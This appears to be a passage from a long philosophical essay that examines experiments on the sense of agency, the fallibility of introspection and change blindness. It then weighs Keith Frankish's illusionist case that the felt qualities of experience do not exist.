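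He also questions whether we infer our sense of agency from a match between thought and action. William James described a patient with no feeling in one arm. While the patient's eyes were closed, his doctor held the arm still and asked him to raise it. When the patient opened his eyes, he was astonished to find that it had not moved. He had experienced trying to raise it, although no action had followed.

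How much Wegner meant to claim is disputed. He wrote in his 2002 book that our sense of being conscious agents comes at the cost of being "technically wrong all the time." He also drew a diagram in which unconscious processes cause both thought and action, with no arrow from the thought to the action. But in the 2003 article he asks whether his argument means that conscious thought does not cause action, and answers that it "does not mean this at all." Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, concludes that he meant only that the feeling of will is an unreliable guide to what causes our actions. Wegner's experiments support this more modest claim, but not the diagram if it is meant to show how all action comes about.

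### Explaining our own choices

People may cause their own actions and still be wrong about their reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers favoured those further to the right, with 12% choosing the pair on the far left and 40% the pair on the far right. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when asked.

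Nisbett and Wilson argued that in such cases people draw on common beliefs about what makes someone prefer one thing to another, rather than observing what influenced them. In support, they found that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the processes that lead to a judgement, which they thought were hidden from us, from contents such as feelings, which they thought we could access. Critics answered that this distinction was unclear, and that it is hard to test cleanly what people can observe in themselves. In the stocking study, for example, position may have made the last pair seem softer. A shopper who said she chose it because it was softer would then be right about how it seemed to her and unaware only of why it seemed that way. Wilson himself later said that the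 1977 claims went too far.

Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed that some of the explanations people give for their choices must be false. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On a few trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants missed most of the switches and explained choices they had not made. A man who had picked a dark-haired woman might say he preferred the woman in the photograph he was handed because he liked blondes. The researchers called this choice blindness. Asked afterwards, 84% of participants said they would notice such a switch. Later experiments found the same effect in shoppers tasting jam and tea.

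People defending a choice they had not made sounded about as sure and as specific as people defending a real choice. If people could normally observe their reasons, the two kinds of explanation would probably differ more.

The experiment shows that a person can sincerely and fluently give a reason that played no part in their choice, without them or a listener noticing anything wrong. It does not show that the participants made their original choices for no reason, or that they could not have given the right reason at the time. The participants also saw the small photographs of strangers only briefly, and had little at stake.

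Some patients with "split brains" show the same thing more dramatically. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of their brains to treat severe epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed a chicken's claw only to the left half of one patient's brain, and a snowy scene only to the right half. When the patient then pointed to matching pictures, his right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The left half, which does most of the talking, had not seen the snow. When asked about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

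The patient explained his action confidently, with no sense of guessing, but surgery had cut off the speaking part of his brain from the action's real cause. Most people's brains have no such break, so a healthy person who explains an action after the fact may be making an informed guess from much better evidence. Sharlow, in *Yes, We Have Conscious Will*, compares this to seeing broken glass and tyre marks and concluding that there has been an accident. Such a reconstruction can be indirect and still correct. The experiments show that we sometimes reconstruct our reasons, but because they are designed to make the reconstruction fail, they do not show how often it fails in ordinary life.

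### Mind-wandering and the control of thought

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applies similar doubts to thinking in *The Myth of Cognitive Agency* (2013). Much of the time, our minds drift from what we are doing to memories, worries and plans without our having decided to think about them, even though we tend to assume that we produce our own thoughts. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010) contacted 2,250 adults through their phones at random moments, and found that their minds were wandering in 47% of the samples.

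Metzinger says that a person has mental autonomy when she can set a goal for her thinking, guide it by reasons and stop it if she chooses. Someone whose mind is wandering usually cannot do this until she notices that it has wandered. Dreamers usually cannot do it either. Counting both dreams and waking mind-wandering, Metzinger estimates that we lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of our conscious lives. He concludes that most conscious thought is an automatic process, closer to breathing than to an action. This gives some empirical support to Lichtenberg's suggestion that we should say "it is thinking."

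The estimate depends on how much control his definition requires. Paul Seli and colleagues have found that people often let their minds wander on purpose, for instance because a task is boring. Someone who does this has chosen to stop directing her thoughts, although she has not chosen each thought that follows. Even unplanned thoughts often concern a person's goals, as when someone washing up finds herself rehearsing a difficult conversation.

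Mind-wandering may not involve an illusion of control either. When people catch their minds drifting, they usually say that they drifted, and do not claim to have chosen each thought. Any illusion is more likely to lie in our general picture of ourselves as thinkers who are nearly always in charge. Metzinger's case against that picture is strong even if the two-thirds estimate is too high, but it does not show that deliberate thinking, such as working through a sum, is also beyond our control.

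### How much of our agency is left

The experiments give good reason to distrust the sense of agency as evidence about causes. We can be wrong about whether we moved something, and false explanations of our choices can feel the same to us as true ones. Libet's evidence about when we decide is weaker, because it depends on a disputed brain signal and on reports whose accuracy nobody can check.

These experiments do not show that the sense of agency is useless. Nahmias compares it with vision, which produces illusions such as the Müller-Lyer lines but serves us well most of the time. The comparison holds only if the sense of agency is also right most of the time, which the experiments do not measure.

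Wegner himself proposed testing whether conscious intentions make a difference by comparing what people do with and without them. Marvan cites an experiment by Volker Zschorlich and Rüdiger Köhling (2013), who used magnetic brain stimulation to study wrist movements. They found that consciously intending a particular movement made the brain circuits for that movement easier to excite, which is evidence that the intention contributed to the movement.

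Most of our intentions also concern more than the next half-second. Nahmias gives the example of deciding to walk to the fridge for a beer. He may not consciously intend each step, but he would not be walking there without the decision. Even if the urge just before a movement never causes it, the earlier decision could still explain why the movement happened. The experiments therefore do not rule out that people control much of what they do through their plans, though they may be poor judges of how that control works.

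## Whether disproving agency also disproves experience

Even if researchers proved the boldest reading of the agency experiments, that no conscious choice has ever caused an action, it would not follow that consciousness, in the sense of experience, is an illusion. The proof would concern what causes our actions, not whether we feel anything at all, and a feeling can occur without causing what it seems to cause.

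### A table that someone else moved

Suppose a woman and a stranger rest their hands on a small table, and it slides across the floor. She feels that she pushed it, but the stranger did all the pushing. A force gauge under her palms, like the ones Faraday used, stays at zero.

The gauge shows that she is wrong to believe she moved the table, but it has no bearing on her belief that it felt as if she did. Calling her impression an illusion assumes that she had it, because without it she would not have been mistaken.

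Nahmias counts an experience as illusory if it represents something as having features that it lacks, so only someone who has the experience can be under the illusion. He therefore sets aside cases in which people act without feeling that they are acting. Patients with alien hand syndrome, whose hand grasps at things without their intending it, have no sense of agency over the hand, so they cannot be misled by one. The same is true of the Victorian table-turners, who pushed the table without feeling that they were doing so.

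In Wegner's "I Spy" experiment, the feeling of willing was part of the data. The experimenters knew that participants who said they had partly intended a forced stop were wrong. They did not question whether the participants had the feeling, and their conclusion gave them no reason to doubt it.

The experiments collected only participants' ratings, though. An illusionist can say that a participant's brain produced the judgement "I meant to do that" without any felt quality. The experiments therefore don't support realism either.

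### Feelings that cause nothing

Epiphenomenalism is the view that experience occurs but has no effects. A drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm, but the barometer does not cause the storm. Similarly, an epiphenomenalist thinks a brain process causes both the feeling of deciding and the movement that follows. If this view is even coherent, we could have experience without authoring our acts, so disproving agency would not by itself disprove experience.

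The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends a position of this kind in *On the Incommensurability of Feeling and Doing*, a review of Wegner's book. He does not base it on Wegner's experiments. Like Nahmias, he thinks occasional mistakes about who moved what do not show that the will is always an illusion.

Harnad argues from the nature of causes instead. If one neural event makes me want to raise my arm and also makes the arm rise, that event is the real cause of the movement. The feeling could be a cause in its own right only if it were an extra force of nature, alongside gravity and electromagnetism. Harnad points out that centuries of research into the paranormal have produced no reliable evidence of such a force. He concludes that we never do anything because we feel like it, although it feels as if we do.

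Harnad is nevertheless sure that feelings exist. He says someone can be wrong that a movement was voluntary, but not that it felt voluntary. He thinks the loss of agency makes the hard problem harder, since it is unclear why we should have feelings that do nothing.

A physicalist can resist Harnad's argument. If a feeling is a neural event, as Strawson believes, it causes whatever that event causes, and physics needs no new force. Harnad assumes that the feeling and the neural event are separate things.

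Epiphenomenalism also implies that feelings do not cause people to say they have them, since it holds that feelings cause nothing. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, compares an inner display of felt qualities that has no effect on the brain to a television left playing in an empty room. The comparison makes the display look pointless, but feelings without effects could still exist. Our reports of them would then be weaker evidence that they do.

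### Who holds which view

Since the two questions are separate, there are four possible combinations of answers, and each has at least one sympathiser.

Nahmias accepts both agency and experience. He concedes that the brain processes behind our conscious intentions might have no influence on our behaviour, but thinks this is highly unlikely. Harnad accepts experience but not agency.

Frankish, by contrast, denies that experiences have felt qualities but describes people as physical organisms "with various levels of self-control". On his account, when information about something spreads widely enough through the brain, a person can use that information to reason and decide.

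Firm defenders of the remaining combination are harder to find. The blogger Jack Thompson comes close in *Why I am not (yet) an illusionist*. He rejects libertarian free will, which would require that physical causes did not settle our choices in advance. He did not accept illusionism about experience when he wrote the post, but in a note added in June 2026 he gave it a probability of about 60%.

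| | Experience is real | Experience is an illusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency is real** | Nahmias: conscious intentions very probably help to cause actions | Frankish: people control themselves to varying degrees, without felt qualities |
| **Agency is an illusion** | Harnad: feelings exist but never cause actions | Thompson, tentatively: no libertarian free will, and probably no felt qualities |

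The people in the bottom row deny different things. Harnad denies that feelings cause actions, while Thompson agrees that his brain makes choices and denies only that our choices are free of physical causes. Someone could share Thompson's view of libertarian free will and still agree with Frankish that people control much of what they do.

Thompson gave up libertarian free will quickly, because he could see how a brain that obeys physical laws might have the impression of choosing freely. It would represent its options but not the firing of its own synapses. He could not find a similar explanation of how he might seem to have experiences without having them, and he still gives this as the reason he is not more confident in illusionism. His difficulty may reflect a limit of his imagination, but it suggests that the case against experience still needs a harder explanation, which the case against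 free will does not provide.

### From errors about causes to errors about experience

In a more careful argument, the agency experiments are evidence about introspection. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings without noticing that their explanations left anything out. If introspection can fail unnoticed when we ask why we did something, perhaps it can also do so when we ask what we are feeling.

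This kind of argument is reasonable, since a witness who has made several confident mistakes deserves less trust on other matters. But how much less depends on what the mistakes were about. A woman who hears a crash in the next room may be wrong about what fell and still be right that she heard a crash. Errors about causes give only weak grounds for doubting experience, so the argument needs cases in which people are wrong about their experience itself.

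In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people make many gross errors about their current experience, even when they have time to reflect on it. He discusses emotion, where people may be unsure whether the experience is entirely bodily and whether all joy has a feeling in common. He also discusses the size of the region that we see clearly.

Frankish suggests a test of your beliefs about peripheral vision. Stare straight ahead while someone holds things up far off to one side. You will struggle to say what they are or what colour they have, though many people assume that their visual experience is sharp and colourful all the way out. Frankish, like Blackmore, thinks people make this mistake because they find detail wherever they look.

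### Change blindness and the "grand illusion"

Change blindness, the failure to notice large changes to a picture, seems to reveal a larger error. Dennett (2005), in *Sweet Dreams*, describes an early experiment by Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark. Viewers saw two nearly identical photographs in alternation, each for 250 milliseconds, with a 290-millisecond blank screen in between. They often took 20 or 30 seconds to spot the change, which by then had happened dozens of times. Without the blank screen, people see such changes easily.

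Few people expect this. In *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion*, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen cites a study in which Daniel Levin and colleagues (2000) described the procedure to people, pointed out the changes in still pictures, and asked whether they would have noticed them. They predicted far more success than viewers actually have.

Some researchers conclude that ordinary people are under a "grand illusion" about how richly they see the world. Cohen asks which of these people's beliefs is supposed to be false. They are right that the world is full of detail, and he argues that most of them have no opinion about whether their brains form a detailed picture of it. The change-blindness experiments also do not show that the brain misses the detail, since viewers look longer at the part of a scene that is changing even when they cannot say what has changed.

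According to Cohen, the only false belief is that we would notice any large change in plain view. People overestimate this ability, much as they do when they think they can always compare the lengths of two lines by eye.

Cohen's argument works better for beliefs about the brain than for beliefs about experience. Someone with no views on visual representations may still believe that she sees the whole kitchen in colour and detail. Change blindness gives her a reason to doubt this but does not prove her wrong, because she may see something without noticing that it has changed. Oxford University Press's website for the textbook *Sensation & Perception* attributes the effect to memory, explaining that viewers see the details of each picture but have trouble remembering them across the blank, even for a split second.

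### Dennett's dilemma

Dennett used change blindness to question audiences of philosophers about qualia. He showed them two photographs of a kitchen in which a cabinet door switched between white and brown. After pointing out the door, he asked whether their colour qualia had been switching before they noticed. He thinks every answer is a problem for someone who believes in qualia.

- "Yes" implies that large and rapid changes in your felt qualities can escape you. You are then not the final authority on them, and a scientist might know more about them than you do.
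- "No" preserves your authority, because your felt qualities change only when you notice a change. But they then seem to consist of nothing more than your judgements. A zombie would also miss the door and judge that nothing had changed, so you would need some reason to think its judgements were worse than yours.
- "I don't know" puts felt qualities beyond your own reach. If science cannot settle the matter either, nobody can. Dennett compares this with the question of whether some of the gold in his teeth once belonged to Julius Caesar. There is an answer, but no one will ever discover it.

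Each answer had supporters in Dennett's audiences, and they were usually surprised that anyone had chosen differently. He infers that philosophers do not know what they are talking about when they talk about qualia.

Someone who answers "Yes" can make that answer easier to accept by distinguishing an experience that changes from an experience of change. To notice that the door has turned brown, a viewer must compare it with what she saw before the blank. She might be right each time about the colour the door appears to be, but fail to make the comparison. Her mistake would then be about how her present experience relates to a past one. That judgment relies on memory, which even Descartes did not think was certain.

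The vision scientist Stephen Palmer made a similar point, accepting that people must rely on memory to detect changes in their own experience. Dennett replied that in that case we have access only to the relations between our experiences, and not to any quality that an experience has by itself. But this does not follow from change blindness alone, because a person who cannot reliably compare her present experience with an earlier one may still know something about the present one.

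Frankish gives an example that does not depend on memory in this way. You look for a jar of pickles in the fridge and cannot see it, then look again and find it on the middle shelf. He asks what that part of the shelf looked like to you the first time. If your experience included the jar, you overlooked something you were supposed to know directly. If it included a blank space, you would have noticed the gap, and there was no reason for your brain to invent another item to fill it.

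A realist could answer that the experience was less definite than the shelf. You saw a crowded shelf without seeing each item as one thing or another. The realist then has to give up the idea that visual experience is like a photograph, with something definite at every point, but can still hold that you experienced the shelf.

The answer "no" is harder to defend. Frankish endorses the philosopher Amber Ross's argument that real properties do not depend on our beliefs about them. If a woman's felt qualities change only because she believes that they have, they look more like features of a fictional character than like real properties. But some real things do depend on belief. A man who becomes convinced that he is blushing, for example, may really blush as a result. A realist can say that noticing the change in the door similarly causes the felt colour to change. But causes can fail, so the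 realist would have to accept that someone might notice the change in the door while the felt colour stayed the same, and so be wrong about their own experience.

The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks both that felt qualities are distinct from our judgements about them and that those judgements cannot be wrong. Realists can escape it by accepting that these judgements can be wrong.

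Dennett thought change blindness showed that scientists would have to find out indirectly whether experience has hidden qualities, not that it has none. The colour-sensitive cells in the eye respond to the door's changing colour throughout, but he expected some parts of the brain's visual system to do so only after the viewer has noticed the change. If researchers had good grounds for identifying felt colour with activity in a particular area, they could say whether the felt colour had been changing, and some viewers would turn out to be mistaken. Many physicalists who believe in experience could accept that.

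### Blackmore's halfway position

Blackmore calls her position delusionism. It denies that there is a continuous stream of experience or a self that watches it, but accepts that there are momentary sensations.

Blackmore compares introspection to opening a fridge to see whether the light is on. It always is, because opening the door turns it on. We could drill a hole in the fridge to check whether the light is on when the door is closed, but Blackmore argues that looking inside the brain can't show which processes are conscious, because nothing there marks some of its parallel processes as conscious and the rest as unconscious. She concludes that there is no fact about which of them were conscious before anyone asked.

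Frankish doubts that this position is stable. If there are moments of felt experience, something about the brain at those moments must make them so. If that something is a physical property, researchers could in principle check whether the brain also has it when the person is not introspecting, and so find out whether there is a continuous stream. If Blackmore denies that such a check is possible, Frankish thinks she should also deny that the property exists, which would make her an illusionist. He suspects she is already closer to illusionism than she admits.

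His reply works against the claim that there is no fact of the matter. It does not refute the weaker claim that introspection cannot reveal what happens when we are not introspecting, and Blackmore needs only that claim to reject the inference to a continuous stream. Frankish's check would also be hard to carry out. To identify the property, researchers would probably compare the brains of people who report an experience with those of people who do not, and Blackmore thinks that asking for a report changes what is there. That would make the property hard to find, but it could still exist.

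She could also say that some moments are borderline cases of consciousness. Schwitzgebel takes this possibility seriously while insisting that experience is real, according to Closer to Truth's *Schwitzgebel's unreliable introspection, indeterminate boundaries, metaphysical humility*. There is no exact moment when day becomes night, but it is certainly day at noon. Similarly, it could be indeterminate whether Blackmore was conscious of checking her watch, even though a person with a bad toothache is plainly in pain. A delusionist who says this can deny that there is a stream of consciousness while accepting that the toothache is felt.

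### How much the errors prove

These cases suggest that introspection is fallible, even about present experience and even when people are careful. That undermines any belief in experience that rests only on introspection being infallible, but it doesn't show that experience does not exist. Schwitzgebel is deeply pessimistic about introspection and is still a realist about experience. The science journalist John Horgan, in *Consciousness and the Dennett Paradox*, agrees with Dennett that we often overrate the accuracy and causal power of our qualia, but finds it bizarre to conclude that they are fictions.

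Frankish would reply that denying felt qualities only corrects how we describe our experience, like learning that we see little colour at the edge of our vision. Change blindness makes it more plausible that we could need such a correction.

However, we can check beliefs about the edge of vision independently, by holding up a coloured object and seeing whether the viewer can name the colour. There is no comparable test for whether a pain has a felt quality. Frankish reports that Ross finds it very hard to describe a plausible case in which someone is wrong about the felt character of an experience while attending to it. She takes this as a sign that our beliefs help to determine what our experience is like. But this difficulty also means that illusionists cannot support their claim about an attended pain by pointing to a similar error that everyone already accepts. They need some other reason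 to think that introspection is wrong about the pain's felt quality.

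## Illusionism and what it denies

Illusionists argue mainly that felt qualities would fit so badly with the rest of what we know that it makes more sense to explain why people believe in them than how they could exist. Frankish gave the best-known version of this argument in 2016.

### Three responses to an anomaly

Frankish starts with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Someone who comes across an apparent case could accept that the power is real and look for unknown psychic forces, which would mean a major revision of physics. She could accept that the power is real but explain it by a known force, such as electromagnetism. Or she could conclude that nobody has the power and work out how the trick is done.

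Frankish divides theories of consciousness into radical realism, conservative realism and illusionism. Radical realists think that explaining felt qualities will take something new, while conservative realists expect present science, or something close to it, to be enough. Illusionists think felt qualities only seem to exist, and try to explain why they seem to. They agree with radical realists that felt qualities would be very strange if they existed, and with conservative realists that we do not need new physics.

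Here "experience" means any mental state that the senses directly produce, such as seeing a tomato or feeling a burn. Frankish uses the word this way to leave open whether such states have felt qualities.

In *Illusionism's discontent*, Katalin Balog says that Frankish presents illusionism as the least unpalatable of three defective positions. She is a physicalist who believes in felt qualities, but her description is fair. Much of Frankish's case consists of objections to the other two positions, both kinds of realism, so it is only as strong as those objections.

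### Where the view came from

Frankish traces the idea to U. T. Place (1956) and J. J. C. Smart (1959), who argued that sensations are brain processes. One obstacle was that a person who reports a green after-image seems to be describing something green, and there is nothing green in her brain. Place answered that there is no green thing, and that she is only saying that what is going on in her is like what goes on when she sees something green. He called the supposed inner qualities mythological, though neither he nor Smart denied that people have sensations.

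Dennett went further in "Quining Qualia" (1988). To "quine" something, in a philosophers' joke, is to deny that it exists when it seems obviously real. Dennett imagined two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy a coffee they used to love. Chase says that it tastes the same as ever but he has stopped liking that taste. Sanborn says that his preferences are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. Dennett argued that neither man can be sure by introspection that he is right. A realist can reply that the problem lies in memory, as with change blindness. But the example also raises doubt about whether the taste of coffee has any quality apart from the taster's response to it.

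From the 1990s, Georges Rey distinguished weak consciousness, which consists of processes of attention and self-monitoring that a computer could run, from strong consciousness, which requires something more that nobody can identify or test for. According to Frankish, Rey notes that we are as convinced that other people have strong consciousness as we are that we have it ourselves. We cannot introspect other people, so our conviction about them must come partly from how they behave. A realist can reply that we know about felt qualities from our own case and reasonably assume that similar creatures have them too. This explains why we believe that others have strong consciousness better than it explains why we are so sure.

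### Strong and weak illusionism

Suppose a woman looks at a ripe tomato and thinks about how its redness feels to her. Some physical property of her visual state, which Frankish calls quasi-phenomenal redness, triggers this thought. The property isn't a felt quality, but introspection typically misrepresents it as one.

Strong illusionists say that her experience has only this kind of redness. Weak illusionists say that the property behind her thought really is felt, and that introspection misleads her only about its other features.

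The physical property behind felt redness may be a mixed collection of brain states, united only by the way introspection represents them. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares sensations to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. The psychologist Richard Gregory built an open structure that looks like this triangle from exactly the right angle. Frankish points out that structures that produce this illusion may have nothing else in common, and that the best way to identify one is to see whether it produces the illusion.

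Frankish argues that weak illusionism is unstable. If the physical property only makes people think they have a felt quality, calling that quality real would be like calling psychokinesis real because people can fake it. Weak illusionists therefore need to say what is felt about the property without privacy, simplicity and indescribability. Frankish thinks nothing is left, and calls the stripped-down qualities "diet qualia."

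He finds the same problem in physicalist theories that identify felt quality with some function, such as the brain's monitoring of its own states. He suggests that these theories seem plausible because a creature with that function would judge that it had felt qualities, but this means they explain the judgement and not the qualities.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz replies that people learn a word like "pain" from examples, so it refers to whatever physical state the examples share. If there is such a state, he argues, realism is true. Frankish answers that a word learned from examples can also carry a description, and that nothing may fit the description.

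Something can exist even if people have false beliefs about it, unless those beliefs are part of what its name means. People learned the word "whale" from examples and wrongly thought that whales were fish, but whales still existed. They also learned the word "witch" from examples, but there were no witches, because the word implied magical powers that nobody had. If our beliefs about the felt quality of pain are like the belief that whales were fish, they can be wrong and that quality could still be a physical property. If they are more like the belief that witches had magic, Frankish is right that the felt quality is an illusion.

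Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, supports the comparison with witches. He argues that even definitions that look innocent, such as Schwitzgebel's list of examples, pick out a concept whose hidden commitments cause trouble for physicalists. He also advises illusionists not to save the word "phenomenal" by redefining it. But a weak illusionist need not describe the felt aspect of pain in other terms. She can say that it is a physical property whose connection with the brain nobody yet understands. Frankish concedes that physicalists can resist him this way if they are willing to leave the connection unexplained.

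### What would be left of subjective experience

If illusionism is true, people lose only the felt qualities that they thought their experiences had. Take a woman who touches a hot pan. Four things seem to happen:

| What seems to happen | What an illusionist says about it |
|---|---|
| She perceives the heat on her fingers | Real: her brain represents the heat and where it is |
| She is in pain | Real: she is in a state that holds her attention, distresses her and makes her want it to stop |
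| She is aware of being in pain | Real: her brain represents the state, so she can think about it and describe it |
| The pain has a felt hurtfulness | Not real: introspection represents the state as having this quality, but nothing has it |

The same applies to sight. Frankish says he can be right that he is seeing a red postbox but wrong that his experience has a reddish feel.

This is why he objects to the claim that illusionists deny consciousness. He uses "consciousness" for states such as seeing and being in pain, whether they turn out to have felt qualities or only quasi-phenomenal properties. In that sense, illusionists and realists agree that consciousness exists. In *The demystification of consciousness*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he accepts that the idea he rejects is so deeply rooted that many people see no difference between denying it and denying consciousness.

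In PRISM's *Keith Frankish*, an interview for a podcast on machine consciousness, Frankish compares felt qualities to the "vital force" that people once thought living things needed. Biologists explained life without it and did not have to deny that anything was alive. The comparison has a weakness. People proposed a vital force to explain things that anyone could observe, such as growth and reproduction, so it was easy to drop once something else explained them. Realists think felt qualities are among the things that need explaining, rather than something proposed to explain other things.

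Whether the woman still has "subjective experience" without felt hurtfulness therefore depends on what we mean by the phrase. She still has everything she could tell a doctor about her pain, including how bad it is and how much she wants it to end, but not the quality that a realist thinks she is talking about when she says how it feels.

### King Lear and talk about feelings

Illusionists do not want people to stop talking about how things feel. Frankish imagines Lucy, who has watched *King Lear* and says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. Nobody on stage was in anguish, but her remark makes sense because she is talking about a fictional anguish. She does not mean the actor's words and gestures, which were not heart-breaking in themselves.

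He suggests that we treat everyday remarks about the quality of experience in the same way. When a man says that his headache feels dull and heavy, he describes something that exists only in the way his brain represents the headache. Most people do not realise this, so they resemble theatregoers who think the events on stage are real. Scientists can still use these reports as clues to what is happening in the brain.

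The comparison may seem to assume what illusionists deny, since Lucy is moved by the play and being moved seems to be a feeling. An illusionist can say that being moved consists of further reactions, such as tears and a wish to comfort Lear, and that these have no felt qualities either. The analogy therefore shows how we can talk sensibly about something that does not exist, but gives no independent reason to think felt qualities are like Lear's anguish. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an online exchange with Frankish, a realist critic insists that felt qualities are real, even though we do not yet understand how brain processes produce them.

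### Two senses of "what it is like"

Frankish thinks that "what a state is like" can mean two things. In the phenomenal sense, a headache is like something because it has a felt quality. In the functional sense, it is like something for a person because her brain represents it to her, much as it represents the chair in front of her. Illusionists accept that our experiences are like something in the functional sense, but think introspection misleads us by presenting them as like something in the phenomenal sense.

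Frankish accepts that if a zombie is just a creature without phenomenal consciousness, illusionists must say that we are zombies. But Chalmers describes zombies as creatures in whom "all is dark inside", and Frankish denies this of us. He thinks that having an inner life consists in being aware of our own states in a way that creates the illusion of felt qualities. A zombie has the same introspective mechanisms as we do, so it would have this awareness too. When we picture it as dark inside, he says, we are picturing a creature with different introspective abilities.

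One objection is that a creature could represent itself as having feelings and still have no inner life. Storing the sentence "I am in agony" would not make a computer suffer. Frankish replies that the illusion depends on far more than a belief, including a complex array of sensory states that affect our thoughts, desires and emotions. He predicts that if we knew everything about these states and our access to them, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had them but lacked an inner life like ours.

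But a zombie has all of these states and effects by definition, and many philosophers think they can conceive of one. Frankish can say that they conceive of it less clearly than they think, because nobody knows the details yet. He admits that his prediction is easy to make and that illusionists still have to show how it could be true.

Balog objects that Frankish is really offering a functional theory of what experience is like, which would make him a conservative realist. Frankish answers that our present idea of what experience is like is not functional, but that we might come to think of our inner lives in functional terms as we learn more. Similarly, learning how a magician performs a trick changes how we see the performance without making the magic real.

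### The argument from anomalousness

Frankish gives several arguments for illusionism. One is a debunking argument, which starts from the idea that we can explain people's belief in felt qualities without supposing that there are any. Another relies on how strange felt qualities would be:

1. Felt qualities seem to resist physical explanation, and only the person who has them can detect them.
2. When something has these features, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.
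3. We could be wrong about felt qualities, because we know of them through introspective representations that we cannot check.
4. So felt qualities are probably an illusion.

Conservative realists question the first premise. Balog argues that when we introspect on a pain, the pain itself is part of the thought. This would make our introspective idea of pain very different from any scientific idea of it, so there would seem to be a gap even if pain is physical. Frankish replies that a thought could contain a brain state without making that state seem non-physical, so Balog's account does not explain why felt qualities seem impossible to explain physically.

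Prinz thinks illusionists demand too much. Scientists use correlations and partial explanations to infer that two things are identical, and he thinks they could do the same for felt qualities and brain states. Frankish accepts that scientists can first infer an identity this way, but expects them to make sense of it eventually. Once chemists knew that water was H₂O, for example, they could work out why it boils and freezes as it does. Nobody can yet do this for pain, though that may only be because we know so little about the brain.

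The second premise is true of some anomalies and false of others. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which observers detected as a faint change in brightness. The American physicist Robert Wood showed that N-rays were an illusion by secretly removing a supposedly essential part of the apparatus, after which the observers went on reporting the effect. Mercury's orbit also drifted in a way that Newton's theory could not explain, but that drift was real, and Albert Einstein explained it with a new theory of gravity.

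The fact that nobody can measure another person's felt qualities does little to show whether illusionism or realism is right. It may make felt qualities look more like N-rays than like Mercury's orbit, which independent observers could measure. But a realist would expect this too, because a felt quality that belongs to one person's experience should be directly available only to that person. The failure to explain felt qualities physically is better evidence for illusionism, at least for someone who expects physical explanations to succeed everywhere else.

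Frankish defends the third premise by imagining a "representational zombie," a creature that has felt qualities but no representations of them. It could not notice, remember or describe its felt qualities, and they would not influence its behavior. He concludes that felt qualities could matter to us only if our brains represented them, and representations can be wrong. Realists who believe in acquaintance reply that we are directly aware of felt qualities whether or not we represent them. Frankish answers that this awareness could not affect our thoughts or speech without a representation, which might be mistaken.

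Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs more support than Frankish suggests. He claims that if there is "even a remote possibility" that we are wrong about felt qualities, their strangeness gives us strong reason to think that we are. Suppose someone thinks there is one chance in a thousand that felt qualities are an illusion, and then decides that their resistance to physical explanation is fifty times likelier if they are an illusion than if they are real. She should raise her estimate to just under 5% and still be fairly sure that they are real.

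An illusionist can object that she should not have started at one in a thousand, because her confidence came from introspection, whose reliability is in question. If that is right, the argument depends more on how far she should trust introspection than on how strange felt qualities are.

### Causes and functions

Frankish also argues that illusionists can better explain why consciousness matters so much to us. We ordinarily think people act because of how things feel, as when someone takes an aspirin because her head hurts. Radical realists struggle to explain this because, as in Harnad's argument, physical causes seem to leave non-physical feelings no role in causing behaviour. Some radical realists, including Strawson, answer that felt qualities belong to the basic nature of matter, but Frankish thinks this puts them everywhere in order to give them a role in our behaviour.

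Conservative realists can say that felt qualities are physical and so have effects, but they must then explain why the qualities seem so magical. Frankish thinks illusionists can explain both the effects and the apparent magic, because a felt quality that exists only as something the brain represents can seem however magical the brain represents it to be.

In 2016 Frankish wrote that felt qualities, as things we represent, have powerful effects on us. Rey pointed out that something that does not exist cannot affect anyone, and that the representations produce all the effects. A child who stays out of the attic because she believes in a ghost is kept out by her belief, not by a ghost. Frankish agreed that he had put it loosely. On his considered view, someone who takes aspirin for a pain is wrong if she thinks that a felt quality made her reach for the bottle, though she is right that her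 pain did.

A weak illusionist can say much the same while keeping felt qualities. She can hold that a physical felt quality made the woman reach for the aspirin, and that introspection makes this quality seem more magical than it is. The argument from causes therefore gives a reason to prefer illusionism to radical realism, but no reason to prefer it to weak illusionism.

Frankish's argument about function has a similar limit. If felt qualities are something added to the brain's processing, it is hard to see why natural selection would have favoured them, whereas an illusion of them might have a purpose. Humphrey has suggested that the apparent magic of sensation makes creatures care more about their own existence and engage more deeply with the world. But a useful belief can also be true, so the usefulness of believing in felt qualities would not show that they do not exist.

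Humphrey now rejects the label "illusionist." He finds it absurd that someone could experience a feel that does not exist, and calls his view "surrealist" instead. Frankish suspects that he is still an illusionist, because Humphrey seems to defend the reality of our responses to stimuli, not of felt qualities separate from those responses.

### Dennett's case for illusion as the default

In a 2016 commentary on Frankish's article, Dennett argued that illusionism should be the default theory of consciousness. He thought we should thoroughly explore the mundane possibility that we are under an illusion before turning to exotic theories, especially since those make few testable predictions.

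Opponents object that this rule does not apply, because illusionists deny what a theory of consciousness has to explain. Frankish answers that this begs the question, because a theory has to explain conscious experience in the inclusive sense, and the two sides disagree about whether that experience has felt qualities. His answer works against someone who simply insists that felt qualities exist. By the same reasoning, illusionists cannot assume from the start that there is only an illusion to explain.

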